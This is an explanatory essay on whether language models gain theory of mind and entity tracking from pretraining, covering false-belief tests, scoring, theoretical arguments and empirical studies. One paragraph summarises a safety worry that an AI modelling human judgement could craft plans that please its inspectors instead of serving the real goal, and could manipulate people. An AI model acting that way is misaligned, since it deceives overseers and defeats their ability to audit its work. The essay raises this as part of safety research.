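# Theory of Mind and Social Knowledge as Byproducts of Next-Token Prediction

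## What is asked, and how a belief test is given to a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People use it when they guess that a friend who missed the announcement of a new address will turn up at the old one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their training from predicting the next piece of a text that somebody has already written, a task with no obvious connection to minds. Since the early 2020s, researchers have argued about whether this task can produce an ability to track what people believe, along with general social knowledge and some model of the person whose words the language model is processing. Much of the evidence comes from a test that psychologists designed for young children.

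### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She poured some milk into her", the token "coffee" might get 30%, "tea" 25% and "shoe" almost nothing. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

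This first and longest stage is called pretraining. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, by the estimate in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Later models were trained on far more. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of openly published models, was trained on 5 trillion tokens, according to *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026).

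A base model has had only pretraining, and it only continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with another question, since lists of questions are common in the training data. To make an assistant, developers add instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers and on people's preferences between competing answers. "Post-training" refers to this and all other stages after pretraining.

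The distinction matters because a tuned model has learned from more than predicting existing text. The GPT-3 version behind the main result of Trott and colleagues had been through instruction tuning, so its score cannot be credited to pretraining alone. They also tested the base version, which did worse. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. Researchers can give every copy the same test to see when an ability appears.

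### "Byproduct", and three different claims

Calling theory of mind a byproduct of pretraining means that nobody trained the model for it. Trott and colleagues point out that GPT-3's designers built in no concept of a social agent, and that its training involved no social interaction or experience of a physical world. But the text it was trained on is full of descriptions of what people know, want and wrongly believe. Some developmental psychologists think children learn about belief partly from such language, including verbs like "know" and "think" and sentences that embed one person's view inside another's statement. A language model provides a rough test of how much a learner could pick up about belief from language alone, although it gets vastly more language than any child.

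People in this debate tend to confuse claims that need different evidence. One is that pretraining *can* produce theory of mind, which a single base model that passed a fair test would be enough to show. A stronger claim is that pretraining *usually* does so, which requires testing a broad sample of models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with downloadable parameters, and 14 of them responded to what a character in a story knew.

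The strongest claim is that pretraining *must* produce theory of mind in any system that becomes good enough at predicting human text. No number of successes could prove this. Proving it would take an argument about what prediction requires, and a very good predictor without the ability would refute it. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) followed OLMo 2 through its training and found no basis for concluding that training on more tokens automatically produces the ability.

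Researchers also disagree about whether passing a test would show anything. The view that Trott and colleagues call the "duck test" holds that behaviour that would convince us that an infant or an ape attributes beliefs should also convince us that a machine does. The opposite view, "axiomatic rejection", holds that a system without a body or a social life cannot attribute beliefs, so a passing score only discredits the test. Someone who holds this view will not accept even the *can* claim on behavioural evidence. A third, intermediate view is that the test works for people but may not work for models, if models reach the same answers by a different process. On this view, the question is partly about what happens inside the network.

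The issue bears on an AI safety proposal that predates most of this evidence. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that does not model human preferences or thinking. Their central worry was that such models make an AI's work harder to audit. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people inspect the plans. If the AI has no model of human judgement, the inspectors' approval is fair evidence that the plans are good. If it has one, it may have found plans that appeal to the inspectors more than they serve the city. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought modelling people was very close to manipulating them, since a good psychological model reveals what people overlook. They conceded that useful tasks are hard to specify without reference to humans, and they noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated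 world seemed much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since built the leading systems on human text. If pretraining alone produces models of people, these systems will have them even if nobody designs them in.

### From chimpanzees to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, used the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them allows predictions about behaviour. To test whether chimpanzees make such inferences, they showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem.

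Correct predictions about other people are weak evidence of theory of mind when those people's beliefs are true. If Maxi knows where the chocolate is, a child can predict where he will look just by knowing where it is. The chocolate's location and Maxi's belief about it lead to different predictions only when Maxi is mistaken. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed a test around such a mistake. Maxi leaves his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to another. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the original cupboard. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite figures of 57% for children aged four to six and 86% for those aged six to nine.

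The best-known version, from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter asked each child where Sally would look for the marble, and added two control questions about where it really was and where it had been at the start. Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children (85%, average age about four and a half) and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, while 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to the marble's real location. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith concluded that autistic children as a group lack a theory of mind, a claim other psychologists have since disputed. The control questions remain useful because they separate a failure to understand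 belief from a failure to follow the story.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months, and about 75% a year later. The youngest children did worse than guessing because they consistently named the object's real location. A score well below 50%, from a child or a model, therefore suggests a consistent error rather than guessing. Children did about equally well whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look or where he thought the chocolate was, but this difference in wording does affect language models.

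### One story in sixteen versions

A base model does not reliably answer questions, so researchers give it a story that stops in mid-sentence and measure the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 new stories of this kind so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The stories have been public for some years, so they might be in the training data of newer models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find them.

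In one of the stories, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge, then goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta decides the wine should be cold and moves it to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve it. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", although the wine is in the fridge.

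Four features of the story vary independently:

| Feature | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| David's belief | False: he is out when Marta moves the wine | True: he watches her move it and then goes out |
| Cue in the last sentence | Explicit: "David thinks the wine is in the" | Implicit: "David goes to get the wine from the" |
| Place that comes first in the text | Garage: he stores the wine, then gets his drink | Fridge: he gets his drink, then stores the wine |
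| Place that comes last in the text | Fridge: Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge | Garage: Marta moves the wine to the fridge from the garage |

Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, made by varying four features with two settings each. Of the resulting 192 passages, half involve a false belief and half a true one. Each passage contains each place name exactly twice, so a model can't find the answer by picking the more frequent name.

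Researchers can also give instruction-tuned models the test as a question in a chat. When Trott and colleagues tried both formats on 21 tuned models in 2026, the question format raised average accuracy by less than three percentage points.

### From probabilities to right and wrong

The score is the log-odds between the two places. Rivière and colleagues compute it as

log-odds = log₂ ( probability of the starting place ÷ probability of the final place )

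Above zero, the model favours the starting place (here the garage). Below zero, it favours the final place. A false-belief passage counts as correct when the log-odds are above zero, and a true-belief passage when they are zero or below. The following probabilities are invented:

| Model and passage | "garage" | "fridge" | Ratio | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, false belief | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | +2 | Correct |
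| Model A, true belief | 0.08 | 0.64 | 1/8 | −3 | Correct |
| Model B, false belief | 0.48 | 0.06 | 8 | +3 | Correct |
| Model B, true belief | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | +1 | Incorrect |

Model B gets half its answers right, which is no better than chance. Yet its log-odds fall by two when David sees the move, so what he saw affects its output. Researchers call this sensitivity and measure it separately from accuracy. They fit a statistical model that predicts the log-odds from all four features of the passages, then refit it without the character's knowledge and check whether the fit is significantly worse. The 14 of 41 language models mentioned above passed this test, which is less demanding than answering reliably.

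The probabilities in each row do not add up to one, because the model gives the rest to other words, such as "kitchen". The score ignores these words, so 0.004 against 0.001 counts the same as 0.40 against 0.10. This could inflate the score of a model that had failed to follow the story. Trott and colleagues checked for this by scoring GPT-3 on its single most probable next word instead, and its accuracy dropped by only about one point.

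When a location's name spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities. If "tool" has a probability of 0.2 and "box" has a probability of 0.5 after "tool", then "toolbox" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Equivalently, the logarithms of the token probabilities can be added to get the logarithm of the word's probability. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for the chance that the word continues, so that the probability of "box" does not include that of "boxes".

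### What the controls rule out

A model that always chose the object's original place would score 100% on false-belief passages alone, even though it ignored what the character believes. With an equal number of true-belief controls included, it would score 50%, the same as guessing between the two places.

The control also detects a subtler shortcut. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart and Older Children Look so Dumb*, discuss the possibility that children follow the rule that people who witness everything act successfully and people who miss something get it wrong. A child using this rule can pass the standard false-belief test without any notion of what the person believes. The rule can fail on a true-belief story in which the character leaves at some point, as David does after watching Marta move the wine.

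Balancing the order of the places keeps a model from getting every passage right by repeating the last place in the text. That rule would work if the false-belief stories happened to end on the garage and the true-belief stories on the fridge. In the balanced set, it gets exactly half of each kind right. The precaution was justified, since GPT-3 did lean towards the starting place when the text gave it first.

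A wrong answer on the control is harder to interpret. Children between about four and seven often pass false-belief tests but fail the true-belief version, and Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments to find out why. Children did not show this failure in a version without spoken questions, and under some conditions they stopped failing when the experimenter warned that some questions were meant for much younger children. This suggests that the children understood belief but were confused by a question with such an obvious answer. Adults also make mistakes. Trott and colleagues had each participant read one passage, and the 613 who remained after attention checks were 82.7% accurate, which is the usual human benchmark for the set.

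A test-taker can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. The psychologists Bloom and German (2000), who argued against using the false-belief test as a measure of theory of mind, note that it also requires following two characters, remembering both locations, and understanding that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*.

The controls also don't rule out every shortcut. A model could learn that "watches" goes with the new place and "while he is away" with the old one, and pass both halves of the set on wording alone. All 12 stories involve an object that is moved. Psychologists also use tests with unexpected contents, such as a crayon box that turns out to contain sweets, and children find these about equally hard. A model that answers correctly about David's wine might not do as well with the crayon box.

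## The argument that predicting human text requires modelling people

Some researchers expected pretraining to produce theory of mind before they had good test results to support this. They reasoned that what people write depends on what they believe and want, so a system that predicts their words well enough has to infer those beliefs and desires. If the argument holds in full, pretraining must produce the ability. Its proponents differ considerably in how strong a version of it they defend.

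### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, gave one of the more careful versions of this argument. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), he imagined an encyclopedia written by three groups of equal size. One group believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Nothing in the text identifies the author's group.

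A guess about the author still helps with prediction. If the first four propositions all come from A, the author probably belongs to the first group, so the fifth is likely to come from A too. Andreas trained a small network solely to predict what came next in 10,000 such articles. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an author who believed A, 33% fitted one who believed B, and the rest fitted only an author who believed both. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, identified the author's group with 98% accuracy after five propositions. This information also affected the output. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A articles 89% of the time.

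For real text, he borrowed a model of action from philosophy. A writer has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D*. Together they lead to an intention *I*, such as convincing the reader of something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*. The training data contain only the utterances, so what a language model learns to approximate is

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led somebody to write *U*. Andreas's example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Few people believe this about a root vegetable, so general knowledge of vegetables is little help. A plausible continuation requires some idea of what else such a person would believe.

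Andreas claimed only that language models *sometimes* form approximate and partial representations of what a writer or character believes, wants and intends, and that these representations influence the text they produce. One of his examples from real text was a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit indicated whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, although the training data did not include the star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Andreas noted that such findings cover only a small part of a person's mental state, and that some text has no communicative intention behind it.

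### From "would help" to "must"

The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski applied the argument to theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) pointed out that human writing is full of characters with conflicting beliefs and desires, so a model that learns to produce such writing would benefit from theory of mind. To interpret his example, "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to understand that Akasha may not be happy and that Floriane may not think she is. In the paper, he argued only that theory of mind *could* emerge because it would be useful. He made a stronger claim two years later in an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, where he said that language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, and that a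 model predicting a person's next word "must model these processes".

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the name janus, makes the most sweeping version of the argument. It argues that if a model's errors on new text kept falling indefinitely, the model would in the limit have to learn every pattern that language records, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. The essay compares such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to objects that obey those laws. A character can have beliefs and aims that the model doesn't share. The characters will also make mistakes, because training rewards realistic text rather than true text, and real people are often wrong.

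The essay explicitly sets aside whether current methods can approach this limit. It also concedes that the available text usually contains far too little information to determine the real-world process behind the next word, and that different rules could fit all the training data but make different predictions about new text.

The fact that mental processes cause language is not enough to support Kosinski's "must". Thousands of individual decisions cause rush-hour traffic, yet a forecaster can predict much of it from the time of day and the date. Whether a predictor needs a model of the cause depends on how much accuracy it can still gain after using simpler patterns.

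### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining measures each prediction by its loss, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 means no loss, 0.5 means 1 bit, and 0.25 means 2 bits. The average over the text is the cross-entropy, and training tries to reduce it. It has two parts:

cross-entropy = uncertainty in the text itself + mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones

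No model can reduce the first part, since even a perfect predictor can't determine whether a writer will choose "sofa" or "couch". The second part falls to zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right for every token, including those that depend on somebody's belief.

The correct probability for such a token is a sum over what the character might believe:

p(word | story) = Σ p(belief | story) × p(word | belief, story)

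In a story, David stores the wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Suppose the story makes it 90% likely that he believes the wine is in the garage and 10% likely that he believes it is in the fridge. If the probability that the next word is "garage" is 0.9 given the first belief and 0.1 given the second, its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

This equation holds whether or not anything computes the right-hand side. A model could arrive at 0.82 because it has seen many sentences like this one, without representing David's belief. The argument therefore also needs the premise that stories vary too much for remembered patterns to give the right probabilities, so that working through beliefs is the most efficient way to get them. That is plausible for a perfect predictor, but for a real model with limited capacity, it depends on how much tracking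 beliefs reduces the loss.

### How much a belief is worth in bits

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a story mentions two places, and the next word depends on where a character thinks an object is. A model that guesses between them gives the right place a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit. A model that tracks the character's belief gives it a probability of 0.9 and has a loss of about 0.15 bits, which is 0.85 bits lower. If one token in 100,000 is like this, the average saving over the whole text is 0.0000085 bits per token.

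A shortcut can capture most of this. Suppose a model has learned only that phrases like "while he is away" favour the first place in the story, and that this gets it to 0.8:

| Method | Probability of the right word | Loss on that token | Average saving per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | None |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 0.0000068 bits |
| Tracking the belief | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.0000085 bits |

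Once the model has the shortcut, real belief tracking is worth only another 0.0000017 bits per token.

A grammar rule that lowers the loss by 0.1 bits on one token in twenty lowers the average loss by 0.005 bits per token, nearly 600 times the reduction from tracking beliefs instead of guessing. Training changes the parameters according to how much each change would lower the loss, so a model tends to learn frequent patterns with large effects on the loss first. If these figures are anywhere near right, a model should learn to track beliefs late, and a small model may run out of capacity before then. A falling loss is also poor evidence that a model has learned to track beliefs, because a model that lacks the ability entirely could have almost the same average loss as one that has it.

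However, the five trillion tokens used to train the larger OLMo 2 model described earlier would still include 50 million of this kind. A model may also learn parts of the ability from other text, such as dialogue, courtroom testimony and explanations of why somebody was surprised. If so, the ability would develop sooner than the calculation suggests.

Andreas also describes two obstacles that the arithmetic leaves out. He compares inferring a writer's mental state to earlier attempts to have programs discover grammar from unlabelled sentences. Those programs often settled on the wrong hidden structure, even when their designers had constrained them much more tightly than a language model. He also notes that working out how a person would pursue a goal can take a long search, while a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) performs a fixed number of steps for each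 token. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, but it does not do so when it simply predicts the next word of a story.

Shortcuts can also produce good test scores, so Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask researchers to examine explanations such as learned associations, as they would with animals. But a simple training task can reward a complicated solution, so its simplicity is not itself evidence that a model has only memorised patterns. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute that inference to misconceptions about optimisation. Finding out what a model has learned requires studying the model itself.

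### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected to a more basic step in the argument. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. Because the intention lies outside the text, they argued, a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it is trained on.

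They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts to reply in place of one of them. It manages the small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

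Andreas's encyclopedia partly answers Bender and Koller by showing that text alone can reveal differences between writers, provided that each document is reasonably consistent with itself. They could accept this result, since the network only learned which strings go together and had no access to what the propositions were about. The disagreement is partly over what counts as success. To predict that David will look in the garage, a model may need only the right relations among "David", "garage" and "while he is away". Bender and Koller's argument gives little reason to think a model can't learn those relations, but more reason to deny that it understands what David believes.

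The bear example is a prediction about behaviour, and it has held up less well, since current chatbots readily suggest ways to fend off a bear. Their success does not show that the octopus would have managed, because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears and weapons, whereas the octopus had only the islanders' conversations.

### Evidence from games, maps and planets

Nobody can write down the true process that generates human text, so it is hard to check whether a model has recovered it. In artificial settings, researchers know the process that generates the text in advance.

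The most favourable evidence comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer never sees the state, but keeps a probability for each possibility and revises it after every symbol. The researchers call this set of probabilities a "belief state". It is the predictor's own uncertainty, and has nothing to do with a character's belief. If the row of probabilities is η and the observer sees symbol *x*, the new row is

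η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries, so that dividing by the result makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their machines emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer who joins at an unknown point sees "01". The random bit always follows a 1, and this 1 follows a 0, so it must be the fixed 1 and the next symbol is random. If the observer sees "10" instead, the machine is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next symbol is a 50:50 guess in both cases, but the two situations lead to different predictions about later symbols, so a predictor that treated them as the same would make avoidable errors.

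Training on the next token can therefore reward information about more than the next token. Shai and colleagues found such information in their transformers. For another machine with 36 belief states, the distances between the ideal observer's belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between states inside the network (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

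The machines had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, a full set of these probabilities would not fit in the network, so a model would have to compress them, and Shai and colleagues do not know what it would discard. Rare distinctions about what a character knows are an obvious candidate. They also did not test whether the networks used the information. A system can hold information without using it, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

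The theory behind these experiments concerns optimal prediction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that little of it may hold when prediction is only very good. They proved that, for a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model that always identifies exactly which tokens can come next has recovered the whole structure, but being almost always right does not guarantee this. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full.

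The researchers then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and one model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the models often predicted different sets of possible next turns. A map reconstructed from one model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. These flaws affected navigation when the researchers forced detours. With random detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 8%.

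Results from other domains are mixed, according to the summary in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026). Models trained on move sequences from the board game Othello represented the board internally, and could use that representation even for positions that no legal game can reach. Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to predict the paths of planets did not recover Newtonian mechanics.

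The training data appear to explain part of the difference. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two Othello models, the one trained on synthetic games did well, while the one trained on real championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that led to the same board as equivalent. Among the taxi models, the one trained on random walks performed best by far, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours. Random data cover strange situations that purposeful players and drivers avoid, so a model trained on them is less able to rely on rules that work only on familiar paths.

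Human text is purposeful, which is a reason to doubt the inevitability argument. Writers often return to certain kinds of misunderstanding, and a model could learn these well without learning a general method for working out who knows what. It would then fail when a story took an unusual turn, much as the taxi models failed at detours. This is only an analogy, though, and text is far more varied than taxi routes. No one has shown how much variety a model would need to learn the general method.

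### Whether children learn about belief from language

The developmental psychologists Jill and Peter de Villiers proposed that children come to understand false beliefs partly by mastering sentences such as "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard". Such a sentence can be true even when the part after "thinks" is false. On their account, this grammatical form gives children a way to represent beliefs that don't match the world.

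A good deal of evidence indicates that language and theory of mind develop together. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) cites studies in which people with minimal exposure to language acquired theory of mind late, and others that link theory of mind to taking part in family discussions and knowing words for mental states. These correlations could arise because children who understand minds learn language more easily. However, *Language and Theory of Mind* (Milligan, Astington and Dack, 2007) pooled 104 studies and found that early language ability predicted later false-belief understanding more strongly than the reverse.

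Hale and Tager-Flusberg tested the causal claim directly in *The influence of language on theory of mind* (2003). Among preschool children who failed false-belief tests, they trained one group on sentences that embed one statement in another. These children improved on both the grammar and theory-of-mind tests. A comparison group that practised relative clauses ("the boy who has red hair") did not make the same gains in theory of mind.

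Kosinski explicitly suggests that models may acquire the ability from stories about people with differing mental states, as children seem to. The studies of children support the idea that language carries usable information about belief. But those children already had years of experience with other people, and they learned the sentences in conversation with an adult who corrected them, whereas a base model has only the sentences.

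## Tracking people and objects through a story

To work out where Sally thinks the marble is, a model has to represent where it was when she left the room and that Anne moved it afterwards. Researchers call this entity tracking, which means updating a record of where things are and what state they are in as a text goes on.

Entity tracking is not enough for belief attribution. A model that tracked entities perfectly but did not represent beliefs would answer "the fridge" in every version of the story about David and Marta, and so fail every false-belief passage. But if belief attribution depends on entity tracking, then entity tracking should appear in training no later than belief attribution does. Researchers can check this by testing successive checkpoints with questions about the physical situation.

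### Beakers that mostly stayed the same

Suppose a chest contains only a key, and the story says that you pick up the key. The text never says that the chest is now empty, but it would make no sense for someone to take an apple out of it in the next sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of such unstated facts inside two models, BART and T5. Both had learned to restore missing or corrupted text, a task closely related to predicting the next token.

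The researchers trained the models further on instructions for pouring and draining coloured liquids in seven beakers, and on transcripts of a text adventure game. They then trained probes to read the state of each beaker or game object from the models' internal activity. With T5, the probes correctly identified the state of 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the game's objects. The original pretraining seemed to account for most of this accuracy. Without the further training, accuracy on the beakers was still 74.1%, while networks that had only the further training reached 62.8% at best.

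Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information. They gave a model two texts that began with the same beakers but described draining different ones. They then copied the model's activity for the beaker drained in the second text into its run on the first text, a technique known as patching. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 then generated were consistent with both being empty. Without patching, the figure was 37.9% for one text and 29.1% for the other.

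Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalyzed the probe's results in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, and its success looked much weaker. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker." Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the starting contents with later changes. The probe was right on 3.1% of these, compared with 86.8% of the rest. The patching experiment also relied on drained beakers, so it shows that the models used the effect of an emptying instruction, but not that they could combine several changes.

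### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a test with fewer shortcuts. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. A shortened example with three boxes shows what the model has to work out:

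| Text so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting description | key | apple, jar | book |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | key, watch | apple, jar | book |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | key, watch | apple | book |
| Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 1 | key, watch, apple | nothing | book |

The objects are everyday items drawn at random, so general knowledge about where things belong doesn't help. Kim and Schuster reported results separately for boxes whose contents had changed. They compared the models with a baseline that randomly chose up to three of the objects mentioned alongside the box.

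GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained mostly on ordinary text, tended to repeat the starting description. So did Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on boxes that had changed, and it still correctly listed a box's complete contents more than 25% of the time after seven changes. It could also track the contents when the two worked examples in its prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test.

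GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 mainly in being trained on a large amount of computer code and on human feedback. To separate their effects, Kim and Schuster tested other models from both series. A GPT-3.5 model trained on code but not on human feedback beat every GPT-3 model, including two with additional training on human demonstrations. Kim and Schuster suggested that code provides a stronger training signal because correct code depends on tracking the values of variables.

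When Kim and Schuster trained the original T5 on the box task, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on new boxes described in the same format. A copy trained from random parameters almost always answered that the box was empty. Pretraining had evidently made the task learnable for T5, even though the model failed the test without further training.

### Adding code, mathematics and instruction tuning

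OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained its models, so the explanation based on code needed a better test. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared pairs of openly available models, where the second model was a version of the first with one kind of additional training. They gave every model the box test with the same two worked examples, apart from small format changes for chat models.

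| Additional training | Pairs | Result on boxes that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 2 and Code Llama; DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder; Gemma and CodeGemma | Clear gains for DeepSeek and for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters; small gains for Llama 2 at 7 billion and for Gemma |
| Mathematics | Llama and FLoat; Mistral and OpenMathMistral; DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Math; Code Llama and Llemma | Small gains at best; Mistral mostly did better without it |
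| Instruction tuning | Tuned and untuned versions of Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma, with and without added code | Gains for models without added code, especially small ones; mixed results for code models |

The amount of code in training may matter as well as model size. DeepSeek-Coder improved clearly at 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama. A 70-billion-parameter model with both added code and instruction tuning had the best result, 64.9% on boxes whose contents had changed at least once.

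*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reported that training a 7-billion-parameter Llama on arithmetic considerably improved its performance on a simpler box task, in which nothing moves. In their mathematics comparison, Kim and colleagues tested the same kind of model on boxes whose contents change. Arithmetic training raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 5.9%, and neither version beat the random baseline.

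These comparisons have confounds. One of the mathematics datasets was about a hundredth of the size of the code data, which could explain its weak effect. The study also included no models trained on an equal amount of additional ordinary prose, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from code and how much from more training.

### Tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the box task measured something other than ordinary reading. In August 2026 they published a study using short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical one, Mia puts a pen in a box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where the coin is now.

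The stories had five levels of complexity, ranging from one object put in one place to four objects that the reader has to follow across four places. In the longer stories, the researchers also varied which object they asked about, to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of how recently the text had mentioned the object.

They recruited 48 native English speakers, who read stories from the first four levels. Participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, either by naming the place or by choosing between two options. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task from that task's results. The remaining participants averaged 75.3% when they had to name the place and 79.3% when they chose. Accuracy at naming the place fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth. Each additional level cut the odds of a correct answer by about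 a third, while the object's position in the story had no significant effect.

For base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations. If the photo is in the bag, "Later, Dora picked up the photo from the bag" should be more probable than the same sentence with "drawer" in place of "bag". Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy in the openly published Pythia family rose with every increase in size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron found that accuracy at 410 million parameters was comparable to that of people.

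OLMo 2 models also generally improved with size, although the 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the one with 13 billion. As complexity increased, the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell by 18 percentage points and the 13-billion-parameter model's by only 7. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, stayed near 100% at every level of complexity. The models had the ability before instruction tuning, which mainly helped them state the answer when asked.

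A model might do well simply because its training text often mentions keys in drawers. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with things that nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, which shows that the substitutions affected their predictions, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the original stories.

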